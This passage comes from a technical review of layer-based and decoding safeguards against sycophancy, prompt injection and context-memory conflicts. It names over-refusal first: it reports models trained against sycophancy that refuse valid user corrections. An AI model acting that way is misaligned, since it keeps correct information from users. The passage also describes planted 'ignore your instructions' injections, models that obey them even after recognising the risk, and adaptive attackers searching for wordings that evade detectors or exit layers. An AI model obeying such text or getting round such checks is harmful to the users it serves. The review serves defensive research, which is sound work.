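| SLED (α = 1) | 2.7 | 4.0 |

Early exit corrects the error only in the second case. DoLa changes nothing in the first case and makes the error worse in the second. SLED strengthens the user's answer in both cases because that answer rose the most across the layers.

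DoLa could still help if the contrast layer favoured the user's answer more strongly than the final layer. That is unlikely in Llama, because DoLa subtracts the candidate layer that differs most from the final one, and the answer will often not have formed yet in that layer.

The closest decoding method with sycophancy as its target compares prompts instead of layers. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes Leading Query Contrastive Decoding, which runs a neutral version of the question alongside the user's leading one:

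new logits = (1 + α) · neutral logits − α · leading logits

Suppose the right answer has a logit of 2 with the neutral question and 1 with the leading one, while the user's wrong answer has logits of 1 and 2.5. With α = 1, the right answer gets 4 − 1 = 3 and the wrong one gets 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. The right answer already led with the neutral question alone, so the subtraction only widens its lead, and it would penalise the user's answer just as much if the user were right. The method also needs a version of the prompt without the user's opinion, as activation patching does.

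A direct test of the layer methods would require fairly few resources. Researchers could select questions as Chen and colleagues did, ask for written answers instead of answer-choice letters, and place the wrong opinion before the question in half the prompts and after it in the rest. They would then score every exit layer and contrast layer against ordinary decoding. The test would also need prompts in which the user is right, because *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models that defer less to mistaken users also tend to accept fewer valid corrections.

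## Injected instructions and attackers who adapt

Unlike a user with a mistaken opinion, who usually still wants the right answer, someone who plants an instruction in a web page or an email wants the model to do something else, and can keep changing the wording until it does. Most research on prompt injection and the model's layers is about detecting these attacks. Very little examines whether an earlier layer still gives the answer the user wanted.

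### Flagging unusual predictions

Belrose and colleagues built a detector of this kind in 2023 with the tuned lens, which reads a prediction from each layer. They knew that false examples change how a prediction develops from layer to layer, and expected injected instructions to do the same. They tested Pythia 12B, which had only been pretrained on text. They gave it multiple-choice questions from nine tasks, both with and without an added sentence that told it to ignore its other instructions and print a particular wrong option.

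For every prompt, they recorded the log-probability of each option at each layer in one list. With 36 layers and four options, the list has 144 numbers. They then trained two standard outlier detectors on lists from clean prompts only, so the detectors could not memorise the wording of the attack. One detector, the local outlier factor, gives a new prompt a high score if its list lies much further from its nearest neighbours than those neighbours lie from theirs.

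The table reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen injected prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Both lens columns use the local outlier factor. The last column shows how the injection changed the model's accuracy (for MC-TACO, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall).

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Middle layer only | Clean → injected |
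|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 67.1% → 0.0% |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 60.7% → 6.5% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 82.9% → 49.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 43.5% → 24.7% |
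| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 72.8% → 31.7% |
| MC-TACO (times and durations) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.40 → 0.06 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 95.5% → 62.6% |

The tuned lens separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly on five tasks and beat the logit lens on most. But following the prediction through every layer added little to detection, since a simpler method did about as well. That method measured only how far the hidden state at the middle layer was from those of clean prompts. The tuned lens beat it only on ARC-Challenge and lost to it on MC-TACO and SciQ.

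Belrose and colleagues note that detection was nearly perfect where the attack had pushed accuracy far below chance. The answer options may also matter, because all five tasks with perfect scores use the same few labels for every question, so their lists for clean prompts should be similar. Science questions have different options each time, and even their clean lists vary widely. The test also had no prompts with a harmless extra sentence at the end, so a detector could have scored well by flagging anything unfamiliar there.

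*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the experiment with OmniLens, a version of the tuned lens that takes far fewer resources to train. It tested GPT-2, Llama 3 8B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama on the nine original tasks and a set of logic questions. On the median task, the attack made the 8B model choose the planted option in 93% of cases and the 70B model choose it in every case.

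On the five tasks where the first study had found near-perfect detection, AUROC averaged 0.997 for each of the three models. Over all ten tasks, it averaged 0.83 for GPT-2 and 0.89 for both Llama models, because every lens did badly on science and logic questions. The logit lens, which needs no training, did just as well on the five easy tasks and averaged 0.84, 0.92 and 0.86 over all ten. Pettyjohn and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens's large advantage in 2023 was probably specific to Pythia models. Their attack used nearly the same sentence as the original, so the results extend the finding to larger models but are little evidence about other wordings.

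### Which layers carry the signal

A practical detector has to work on text from any source, without a set of clean prompts for each task. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIShield*, trained one on 20,000 texts, half of which contained an instruction. Their method runs the text through a model and applies a linear classifier to the last token's hidden state at one layer. To choose the layer, they trained a classifier at every layer and kept the one that did best on held-out examples.

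The best layers were 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 34 of 80 in the 70B version and 27 of 36 in Qwen3 4B Instruct. The final layer was never the best, perhaps because its hidden state is specialised in predicting the next token. In the version of Llama 3.1 8B without instruction tuning, no layer worked well. Zou and colleagues infer that a model's hidden states reliably mark instructions only after the model has learned to follow them. The detector from 2023 worked on a model without instruction tuning, but it only had to find prompts that differed from others in the same task.

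With the 8B model, PIShield missed 1.4% of the injected texts and flagged 0.5% of the clean ones, averaged over several datasets. Its alarms are less reliable when injections are rare. If 100 documents in 100,000 contain one, the detector should catch about 99 of them and also flag about 500 clean documents, so only about one alarm in six would be real. Clean documents may also contain legitimate instructions, such as an emailed request to return a form by Friday. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that PIShield can flag these too, because it detects instructions of any kind.

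### Attacks that fail and attacks that succeed

An injected instruction does no harm if the model ignores it. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested whether five kinds of internal signal respond to the presence of an injection or to its success. They collected 2,000 attacks for each of two recent open models, Qwen3.6 35B and Gemma 4 26B, and placed each attack in a document for the model to process. According to a judge model, Qwen followed the planted instruction in 800 cases and Gemma in 569.

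They adapted these methods to a common prompt format:

- PIShield, which classifies the hidden state of the last token in the prompt.
- The Jacobian lens, which translates hidden states into words that the model could go on to use, and which they searched for concepts related to attacks.
- Attention Tracker, which measures how far certain attention heads turn away from the user's instruction.
- Role Confusion, which tests whether the hidden states of the planted text resemble those of a system message.
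- An exposure probe, a classifier trained to tell whether the model has just read an injection.

The next table gives the AUROC of each method for successful and failed attacks, compared with the same 1,000 harmless documents.

| Method | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
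| Attention Tracker | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Role Confusion | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Exposure probe | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |

PIShield and the Jacobian lens were better at detecting failed attacks, while the other three detectors were better at detecting successful ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy for the model to recognise and so easy to refuse, while a subtler one leaves a weaker trace of recognition and influences the response more. On Gemma, the Jacobian lens could hardly distinguish successful attacks from harmless documents. Of the five detectors, it is the most similar to the logit lens, since both turn hidden states into words. Its result is therefore a poor sign for detectors that depend on readable predictions.

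The comparison is less fair to PIShield than to the others because Zou and colleagues designed it to read only the untrusted text. Here it received the whole prompt, which always contained the user's own instruction. Attention Tracker flagged 98% to 99% of clean long documents in Zou and colleagues' tests, which ran it on a much smaller model. Successful and failed attacks may also differ in length, source or style, and a method could respond to those differences rather than to whether the attack succeeded.

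Gupta and Tembey summarise other work that supports the same conclusion. In one study, a classifier detected perfectly whether a prompt contained an injection, but its score predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.71. A classifier trained to predict attack success reached 0.95. Another study examined 634 steps in which Qwen3 8B, working as an agent, had read an injection and the exposure probe had flagged it. In 47% of these steps, the model explicitly recognised the risk but still took an action that did not defend against it.

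### From a warning to an answer

A detector lets an operator block a request or remove a suspicious document. The user may then get no answer, or one that lacks the document's useful content. Early exit and layer contrast would have to do more, because they are supposed to return what the model would have written without the planted text.

Only one published experiment appears to have tested early exit against injected instructions. Halawi and colleagues added a sentence to GPT-NeoX's prompts that told the model to ignore its instructions and output "NONE", and measured accuracy at each layer on eight classification tasks. As with false examples, the middle layers did better than the last one. Stopping at layer 20 of 44 gave higher accuracy than running the full model, and on some tasks it also beat the full model's zero-shot accuracy.

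Halawi and colleagues call the analysis preliminary, and it covers one model from 2022 and one fixed sentence. They stopped the model at layer 20 in this test, but at least seven layers later for false examples. If injection requires the earlier exit, an operator would need to know which kind of error to expect. The planted answer, "NONE", isn't a label in any of the tasks. Their main experiments compared only the permitted labels, and if they scored this test the same way, the model could not have answered "NONE". The test would then show that the sentence disrupts the choice of label late in the model, which is a milder problem than obeying an attacker.

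No published study appears to have tested DoLa or SLED on prompt injection. Wynn and colleagues' risk-control experiments didn't test prompt injection either, because their harmful contexts were false examples and paragraphs that lacked the answer.

*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) offers indirect support for the idea that compliance takes hold late. A simple classifier could tell injected inputs from harmless ones with at least 80% accuracy from the first layer onward, but interventions changed the model's behaviour most at layer 24 of what appear to be 36. The study used prompts that the model obeyed in some sampled responses and resisted in others. Replacing the hidden state at layer 24 with the average from resistant runs raised the probability of resistance from 0.57 to 0.93. Using the state from one resistant run with matching content raised it to 0.87.

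An exit before layer 24 might therefore avoid some of the compliance. But the study also found that the signal to comply originates before layer 24 and is concentrated there, so earlier layers already carry some of it. An early exit could also resist the injection without completing the user's task. In the experiment, the layers after the replacement ran as usual and could still produce a sensible response, but an early exit would discard them. For a task such as summarising a web page, the summary would have to come from a middle layer, and middle layers are much worse at generating answers than at choosing between labels.

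A layer where an attack is easy to see may be a poor place to intervene. Pettyjohn and colleagues found this with toxic language in Llama 3 8B. They ranked six types of component, such as the inputs and outputs of the MLPs, by how much toxicity the lens showed in them and by how much altering them reduced toxicity. The two rankings were negatively correlated (−0.43). MLP outputs showed the least toxicity, but altering them reduced toxicity the most, by 34%. MLP inputs showed a lot, and altering them made the model more toxic. The experiment did not involve injection, but it gives a reason not to choose an exit layer from a detector's scores.

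### What the attacker knows

An attacker who knows nothing about the defence can try several wordings and keep the one that works. An attacker who can query the system also learns which attempts fail. If the model is open and the settings are published, an attacker can run the whole defence privately and search for text that defeats it before sending anything. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of stronger adaptive attacks, found that attackers who adapted to published defences, including people working by hand, could get past them.

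Repeated attempts alone change the arithmetic. If a detector misses 1.4% of attacks and every attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts gets through is

1 − 0.986^50 ≈ 0.51

Real attempts aren't independent, and some that escape the detector will fail to influence the model. But an attacker who learns from each failure should do better than one who guesses blindly.

Zou and colleagues tested PIShield against an attacker with full access to both the model and the classifier. A program searched for wordings that the classifier would label as clean but that would still make the model produce the attacker's response. PIShield still detected all the attacks in three datasets and 98% in the fourth. Zou and colleagues suggest the two goals conflict, because text that works better as an instruction also looks more like one.

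If this is right, detectors have an advantage over early exit, because the attacker has to satisfy two demands at once. The evidence is limited, though. Each dataset had 100 examples, and even with no misses in 100, the true miss rate could be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level. The search also stopped after 100 steps, and Zou and colleagues don't report how often the optimised text controlled the model, so the low miss rate could partly reflect a weak search.

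### Why the assumptions may fail

The guarantee on Wynn and colleagues' confidence threshold limits only the average loss on prompts like those in the calibration set. Such a guarantee is reasonable when the errors in a prompt are accidents. But an attacker chooses the context after the operator has set the threshold, so the resulting prompts may not resemble those in the calibration set.

Protection against an attacker would require a limit on the loss from the worst context c for each question x:

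average over x of [the largest loss(λ, x, c) for any c that the attacker could write]

The average loss against an attacker who adapts can be far higher than the ordinary average. Suppose there are 100 wordings of a planted instruction, and each one works on a different 1% of the questions. If the calibration set contains a random mixture of them, the average loss is 0.01, well within a tolerance of 0.05. But an attacker who can find the right wording for each question succeeds every time, which raises the average loss to 1.

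An operator could narrow the gap by running an attack program against every candidate threshold and calibrating on the resulting losses. The same statistical test would apply, because it requires only a representative sample of questions and a loss for each threshold. But the guarantee would cover only that program with that amount of searching, and a better attacker could still push losses above the limit.

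In their impact statement, Wynn and colleagues write that their approach "does not provide strong guarantees for specific worst-case prompts" and that automated risk control may give users a false sense of security. They leave rare but serious failures to future work. They also leave open how to handle prompts that contain both helpful and harmful context. Injection usually produces such prompts, because the planted sentence sits inside a document the user needs.

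Detectors also depend on familiar inputs. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) notes that earlier studies of prompt injection rarely checked whether their training and test examples came from overlapping sources. Gupta and Tembey cite one study in which classifiers partly learned to recognise the dataset and did much worse on a dataset left out of training. In another study, the length or position of the text could explain a nearly perfect score. An attacker can change such features without weakening the instruction.

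Early exit also works only if the error appears in the late layers. Researchers can measure once where accidental errors appear and then rely on the result, but an attacker may be able to make the error appear earlier by changing the wording. A model that stops at layer 20 is itself a 20-layer model, and people can search for text that misleads it just as they can for the full model.

Layer contrast and early exit are vulnerable to opposite errors. As in the earlier examples with a false document, DoLa strengthens a wrong answer that becomes more probable than the right one after the contrast layer, an error early exit can avoid. If the wrong answer's lead over the right one was larger at the contrast layer than at the final layer, DoLa can correct it, but early exit would return it.

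An attacker who knows which method the operator uses can therefore look for a wording that takes effect at the depth where that method fails. No published study appears to have measured how far rewording an attack can shift the layer at which a planted answer takes over, so the experiments above show late compliance only for the attacks they tested.

Confidence is the third thing an attacker can influence. Early layers are often confident in wrong answers even without an attack, and an injected instruction can make this worse. On three of Belrose and colleagues' tasks, the model's accuracy fell to zero. They don't report its confidence, but a model that obeys a command to print a particular word is usually confident about the next token. A confidence rule would then return the planted answer instead of falling back to the question alone.

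The fallback is also of little use for many of the tasks that attackers target. A model can answer a factual question without a document, but it can't summarise an email that it hasn't seen. Where the fallback does work, an attacker could add text that lowers the model's confidence and so make the system ignore a document that the user needed, even if the attacker never controls the answer.

Wynn and colleagues expect methods that use intermediate layers to remain viable in more advanced models, citing evidence that these layers reliably encode harmful intent even when someone is trying to hide it. That evidence comes from work on training models to interrupt their own harmful output, but an injected instruction need not be harmful in this sense. A request to recommend a certain brand of headphones would be acceptable from the user and is a problem only because it came from a web page. To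 detect such an instruction, a layer would have to encode who gave it, which the Role Confusion method tries to measure.

The reply is also stronger for detection than for early exit. A model may represent an attack clearly and obey it anyway, as Qwen3 8B often did. Detecting a suspicious sentence doesn't produce the summary or answer the user asked for. A safeguard could use the detection to decide when to exit early, but it would still need a layer at which the right answer ranks first.

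### A test with adaptive attackers

Testing whether layer methods protect against injection would require attackers who can adapt to each method. The test should compare ordinary decoding, early exit at a fixed layer, early exit with a confidence threshold, DoLa, and a detector that removes suspicious text. Each attacker should know the full system and have the same limits on attempts and computing time. Ordinary decoding also needs attacks adapted to it, because a fixed set of attacks would make this baseline look too strong.

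The researchers should first limit how much performance each method may lose on ordinary tasks. A model that exits after layer 1 would resist nearly every injection, because it can't follow any instruction, including the user's. A fair rule might allow a loss of at most one percentage point on clean requests and discard settings that lose more. The clean requests should include some with long documents, some that need written answers and some with harmless text that contains instructions. The attackers would begin their search once the settings were fixed.

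*Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) shows why the results need all of these measurements. It tested a defence that adds a few specially trained tokens to the start of the input. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the defence did not reduce measured answer quality on ordinary requests (26.5% without it, 27.0% with it). It cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 51.4% to 0.5%, but attacks whose wording a program had optimised still succeeded 37.5% of the time, down from 94.7%.

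A test of early exit should record both the success rate of attacks and whether the model completed the user's task, because a garbled answer from a middle layer would otherwise count as successful resistance. It should also report how results change with the number of attempts, and use attacks from sources that were not used to choose the exit layer or train the detector.

On tasks with short answers, researchers could measure the share of successful attacks in which the user's answer ranked first at some layer in the second half of the model. This share is the most that a perfect rule for choosing among those layers could recover. If it stays high after attackers adapt to early exit, a better exit rule is worth looking for. If it falls close to the rate expected from guessing among the options, no choice of layer will bring the user's answer back, and the hidden states are useful mainly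 for flagging attacks.

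## When the context is right and the model is wrong

Unlike planted instructions, documents and users' opinions are often right when they contradict the model. A safeguard that makes a model rely less on its context will prevent some errors, but it will also keep the model from accepting corrections.

### Context-memory conflict

When the prompt disagrees with what a model learned in training, researchers call it a context-memory conflict. The table shows what happens when a method pushes the model towards its memory.

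| | Memory right | Memory wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Context right | No conflict, so little should change | Harm: the model keeps its mistake |
| Context wrong | Help: the model keeps its right answer | No gain: both sources give a wrong answer |

Updated facts and users' valid corrections belong in the upper right cell, while context-induced errors belong in the lower left. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave a LLaMA model a document that listed Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022, then asked how many times Argentina had won. The model answered "Two", which was correct until 2022. A user's correction might be a note showing that Max Bruch wrote a violin concerto the model had attributed to Tchaikovsky.

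Whether such a method helps overall depends on how often each kind of conflict occurs. Suppose a company's assistant answers 1,000 questions from documents and always follows them. In 100 cases the document is right and the model's memory is out of date, and in 20 cases the document is wrong and the memory is right. A method that switches the model to its memory in half of the conflicts of each kind would correct 10 answers and spoil 50.

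Early exit has the same problem, because the layers' probabilities don't show which source is right. In the earlier example of a false document, the document's answer overtook the remembered one in the later layers. If the document had been right and the memory outdated, early exit would have replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, while DoLa would have strengthened the correct answer. GPT-J lost only 1.5 points from early exit when its examples were correct, but those tasks didn't require any new facts from the prompt.

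The task also determines whether a model should rely on the context or on its own knowledge. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) identified each model's beliefs, then gave it passages that supported or contradicted them. When told to use only its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 was 89.2% accurate with a supporting passage and 33.7% accurate with a plausible contradicting one. When told to use only the passage, it was about 31 points less accurate with an implausible contradicting passage than with a supporting one. The model relied on passages it should have ignored and neglected passages it should have used, so always shifting it toward the context, or always away from it, can't correct both errors.

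An instruction in the prompt can tell the model, for each request, whether to favor the context or its own knowledge. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a single false sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. In a separate test, five models followed the sentence almost every time when the prompt told them to rely on the document. When it told them to use their own knowledge, the rate fell to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model. Such an instruction needs no access to the model's layers, but whoever writes it has to know which source to trust.

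Contradicting context is less likely to change a model's answer when the subject is well known. After Llama 4 Maverick had given its own answer, a contradicting sentence changed that answer 84.6% of the time for obscure subjects and 53.8% for popular ones. This resistance is sensible for stable facts, such as who directed a film, but famous facts can change too, as Argentina's record did.

### Strengthening the context

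Shi and colleagues were trying to solve the opposite problem from the one a context safeguard addresses: models that ignore a good document. Their method, context-aware decoding, runs the model with and without the document and exaggerates the difference:

new logits = (1 + α) · logits with context − α · logits without context

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Two" has a probability of 0.50 with the document about Argentina and 0.80 without it, while "Three" has 0.40 with it and 0.05 without it. Ordinary greedy search picks "Two". With α = 1, each answer's weight is the square of its probability with the document, divided by its probability without it. The weights are 0.31 for "Two" and 3.2 for "Three", so the updated answer is about ten times as likely.

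The same formula can also weaken the influence of the context. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary decoding, values between 0 and −1 reduce the context's influence, and −1 removes it completely. Below −1, the formula pushes the model away from whatever the context suggests. Leading Query Contrastive Decoding, the sycophancy remedy that subtracts the prediction made under the user's leading question, works this way, and at a strength of 1 it is equivalent to α = −2.

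With context-aware decoding, LLaMA-30B gave the passage's altered answer on 37.7% of NQ-Swap questions, up from 9.6%. On the original questions with unaltered passages, its accuracy rose from 23.8% to 34.0%, presumably because it had often answered without using the passage. FLAN-T5, which had been trained on these questions, already scored above 80% and lost 1.5 to 3 points with context-aware decoding.

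Shi and colleagues also asked models to complete proverbs with an unexpected word, such as ending "Better late than" with "early". LLaMA-30B did so 25.8% of the time with ordinary decoding and 50.6% with the new method. The method might also make a model more likely to follow an instruction planted in the context.

### Predicting a conflict first

Context-aware decoding changes every answer, including those where the document and the model agree. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, propose DCRD, which first predicts whether there is a conflict:

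1. For each attention head, compare the average attention it pays to the context with the average it pays to the model's own output.
2. Feed these scores to a small trained classifier, which predicts whether the context and the model's memory conflict.
3. If it predicts no conflict, use ordinary greedy search. If it predicts one, use context-aware decoding with a strength that depends on the attention scores.

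The next table shows accuracy in percent. The low-conflict figures are averages over three ordinary question sets (Natural Questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA), and the high-conflict figures are averages over two sets with altered passages (NQ-Swap and Counterfacts).

| Model | Low conflict: greedy | Context-aware | DCRD | High conflict: greedy | Context-aware | DCRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.3 | 58.8 | 78.5 | 35.2 | 47.5 | 55.8 |
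| Llama 2 13B | 74.8 | 57.6 | 79.0 | 44.7 | 58.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.1 | 59.8 | 83.4 | 47.7 | 56.8 | 66.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.2 | 33.7 | 69.2 | 43.6 | 47.0 | 58.1 |

Applying the contrast to every question lowered all four models' accuracy by at least nine points when there was little conflict, and it halved Mistral's. DCRD avoided these losses and also did better on the altered passages.

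Most of DCRD's advantage on questions without a conflict seems to come from the classifier. Zhou and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on their own benchmark, ConflictKG, which has matching passages with and without a conflict. On the passages without one, context-aware decoding scored 82.0%, DCRD without its classifier 83.2% and the full method 87.3%. Varying the strength of the contrast matters less, partly because it can only range from half to full strength at the published settings. The published formula also weakens the contrast when the model attends more to its own output than to the document, which is the opposite of the stated aim.

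On questions without a conflict, DCRD scored 87.3% and greedy search scored 78.1%. This gain is larger than the method's description suggests, because a perfect conflict classifier would send all of these questions to greedy search and score the same 78.1%. DCRD's higher score must come partly from questions that the classifier sent to the other path. The classifier may be detecting that the model is making too little use of the passage, whether or not the passage contradicts the model's memory.

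The scoring is a bigger limitation for a safeguard. The GPT-4o judge accepts any answer that the document supports, even if the researchers falsified the document, so the high-conflict results measure how often the model follows the passage. DCRD predicts whether the model's memory and the context disagree, but not which is right, and it always favours the context when it intervenes. A version that favoured memory could leave most undisputed answers alone, but it would still reject updated facts. The classifier also works less well on unfamiliar data. Training it on NQ-Swap instead of ConflictKG lowered Llama 2 7B's ConflictKG score from 81.1% to 76.9%.

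### Refusing valid corrections

Resistance to users can go too far in the same way. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (August 2026), Ma, Zou and colleagues measured two kinds of changed answers separately. In one test, a model had answered correctly and the user then suggested a wrong answer without evidence. In the other, the model had answered wrongly and then received a reference note supporting the right answer.

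Before any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B changed 70.5% of its right answers under pressure and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones after seeing the evidence, averaged over four datasets. Qwen3-8B changed only 17.1% of its right answers and corrected 53.7% of its wrong ones. Both models corrected fewer answers when the user presented the same evidence as a personal opinion.

The researchers then trained four models to keep their right answers under pressure, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama 3.1 yielded to pressure 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also accepted valid corrections 53.7 points less often. The training reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. In nine of those 12, the model also became less willing to accept at least one form of evidence,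 though some of these drops were only a point or two. On questions about obscure people and works, however, Llama yielded 41.9 points less often and accepted more corrections.

Training on both goals at once helped, but in seven of the 16 combinations the two still did not improve together. Ma and colleagues found a possible reason. On TruthfulQA, the two behaviours shared between 32 and 45 of the 50 MLP units that contributed most to each, and their attention heads also overlapped heavily. The study tested training and steering, not early exit or layer contrast. But if both behaviours use the same components, skipping the layers that contain them would probably affect both.

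In an older study of image models, *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2024) found a more extreme case. They asked LLaVA-1.5 questions about pictures and then told it to change its answer. The table shows how often the model gave up a right answer and how often it accepted a correct replacement for a wrong one. The last column is the second rate minus the first, so a higher value means the model was better at choosing when to change.

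| Version of LLaVA-1.5 | Gave up right answer | Accepted correction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.6% | 98.6% | 4.0 |
| Prompt to be confident | 86.8% | 88.2% | 1.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.4% | 42.1% | 16.7 |
| DPO | 5.4% | 1.7% | −3.7 |
| More attention to the image, layers 16 to 32 | 64.4% | 67.0% | 2.6 |

The original model accepted almost any correction from the user, valid or not. After DPO, it refused almost all of them, even though the training data included valid corrections. DPO barely changed accuracy before the user's challenge (84.7% to 84.3%), so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem. Only supervised fine-tuning clearly made the model more selective. Changing attention only in the later layers reduced acceptance of valid and invalid corrections alike by about 30 points.

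### The cost of using fewer layers

Early exit can also do harm when the context is accurate, because a model may need its last layers to solve a problem. Wei and colleagues applied their ideal exit rule to GSM8K as well as to MMLU. When accuracy was allowed to fall by up to five points, Llama 3 8B could skip only 0.04% of its layers, Llama 4 Scout 0.18% and Qwen3-8B 0.62%. For Llama 3 8B, that is about one skipped layer per 80 tokens.

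Shen and Zou (2026), in *River-LLM*, report much more room for early exit in a small model, Llama 3.2 1B. They added trained exit layers and let each token exit at the first layer whose prediction matched the final one. The theoretical speedup on GSM8K was 3.3 times, with a 6% drop in accuracy. As in CALM's news summarization test, the rule requires knowing the final prediction in advance, so this speedup is a best case.

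Studies that permanently remove layers also suggest how much reasoning depends on depth, although they often remove middle layers and keep the last ones. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Qwen3-8B. Its MMLU score fell slowly, but its score on AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, dropped to nearly zero once a tenth of the layers were gone. The paper's introduction says that removing a single layer caused a collapse on AIME24, but its detailed tests found that the model could still benefit from longer reasoning after losing one layer. It largely lost that benefit after losing two or three.

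The shortened models often got stuck repeating themselves. With one layer removed, s1.1-7B correctly found the prime 17 in a competition problem, then repeated the same statement about what 17 divides until it reached the length limit. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 10,000 examples repaired only part of the damage.

The position of the missing layer matters too. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that removing one layer could sharply reduce scores in mathematics and programming, while classification was relatively robust. Removing some layers made almost no difference. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), Qwen3-8B's GSM8K score dropped most when layers such as 6, 23 and 35 were removed, and the largest drop exceeded 50 percentage points. Layer 35 is at or next to the end of the model, so almost any early exit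 would skip it.

Long answers give small errors more chances to matter. If each token has an independent probability r of containing a mistake that ruins the answer, the probability that an answer of T tokens survives is

(1 − r)^T

With r = 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 tokens, 37% for 1,000 and 2% for 4,000. Real errors aren't independent, since a model can correct a mistake or fall into a loop that makes recovery less likely. But the formula shows why a method that seems safe on one-word labels can fail on a long solution.

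Some papers use "early exit" for a different technique, which stops a model's written reasoning early but still runs every layer for each token. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026) used it on difficult mathematics with an average accuracy loss of no more than 2%. That result doesn't show that a model can safely skip layers.

### Answers that the lens misses

Some of the loss from early exit comes from reading the answer badly from a layer that contains the necessary information. *SimLens for Early Exit in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares direct readouts with SimLens, which stops the full computation at an intermediate layer and runs only the hidden states of the start token and the answer token through the remaining layers.

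At layer 24 of LLaMA-7B, SimLens answered 70.6% of school science questions correctly, and a direct readout answered 20.4%. At layer 16, SimLens answered 84.9% of yes-or-no questions correctly, while the direct readout got none right. Guessing yes or no would be right about 50% of the time, so the readout was probably returning other tokens. SimLens's advantage was much smaller in some cases. With Vicuna-7B, for example, it scored 75.4% on the science questions and the direct readout scored 72.9%.

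The tuned lens didn't reliably solve this problem. A version trained on the science questions reached at most 52.6% on the yes-or-no questions, while the ordinary logit lens reached 83.9% at its best layer. An operator who trains a lens on one task should therefore test it on other tasks before using it for early exit.

SimLens might also suit a safeguard because its two tokens pass through the late layers but can no longer attend to the examples or documents in the prompt. Halawi and colleagues found that removing GPT-J's late attention protected it from false labels about as well as an early exit did. SimLens might give similar protection while keeping the late MLPs, but it would also prevent the late layers from attending to a correct document. The published tests used ordinary questions with one-token answers, so they don't address either possibility.

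### Missing states and restricted access

A token that exits early leaves gaps in the stored states that later tokens use for attention. CALM fills these gaps by copying the exit layer's state, which only approximates the missing states.

Shen and Zou describe three alternatives. A system can compute the missing entries later, which takes time. It can hide the affected tokens from later layers, which reduces accuracy. Or it can require each token to exit no later than the one before it, which prevents the gaps but can keep the model from using all its layers on a hard word late in an answer.

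Their own solution sends the token through compressed copies of the remaining layers, which fill in the missing entries. It made generation 1.53 to 2.16 times as fast on mathematics and programming tasks. But like LayerSkip, it would be a poor safeguard, because close copies of the late layers would probably bring back any error those layers add.

A safeguard can avoid the gaps more simply. If every token exits at the same layer, no later layer needs the missing entries. If the exit layer varies, the system can still run all the layers for every token, because it doesn't need to save time.

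Operators who use early exit to save computing time face a further problem when they process several requests together. *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX* (2025) tested rules that make a group of tokens exit or continue together. Exiting when any token was ready, or when most were, lost most of the early-exit model's accuracy. Waiting until all were ready meant the group almost never exited. A safeguard that used such a rule could end one user's computation early because of another user's prompt.

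All of these methods need access to the model's internals, which a company has if it runs its own model. Early exit and DoLa need hidden states or the predictions made from them, DCRD needs attention maps, and context-aware decoding needs the logits from two runs. In their image study, Li and colleagues could compare the answer options' logits in open models, but for Gemini and GPT-4V they had to search the written reply for an option. A customer who receives only text can still change the prompt, or ask the question with and without the document and compare the answers.
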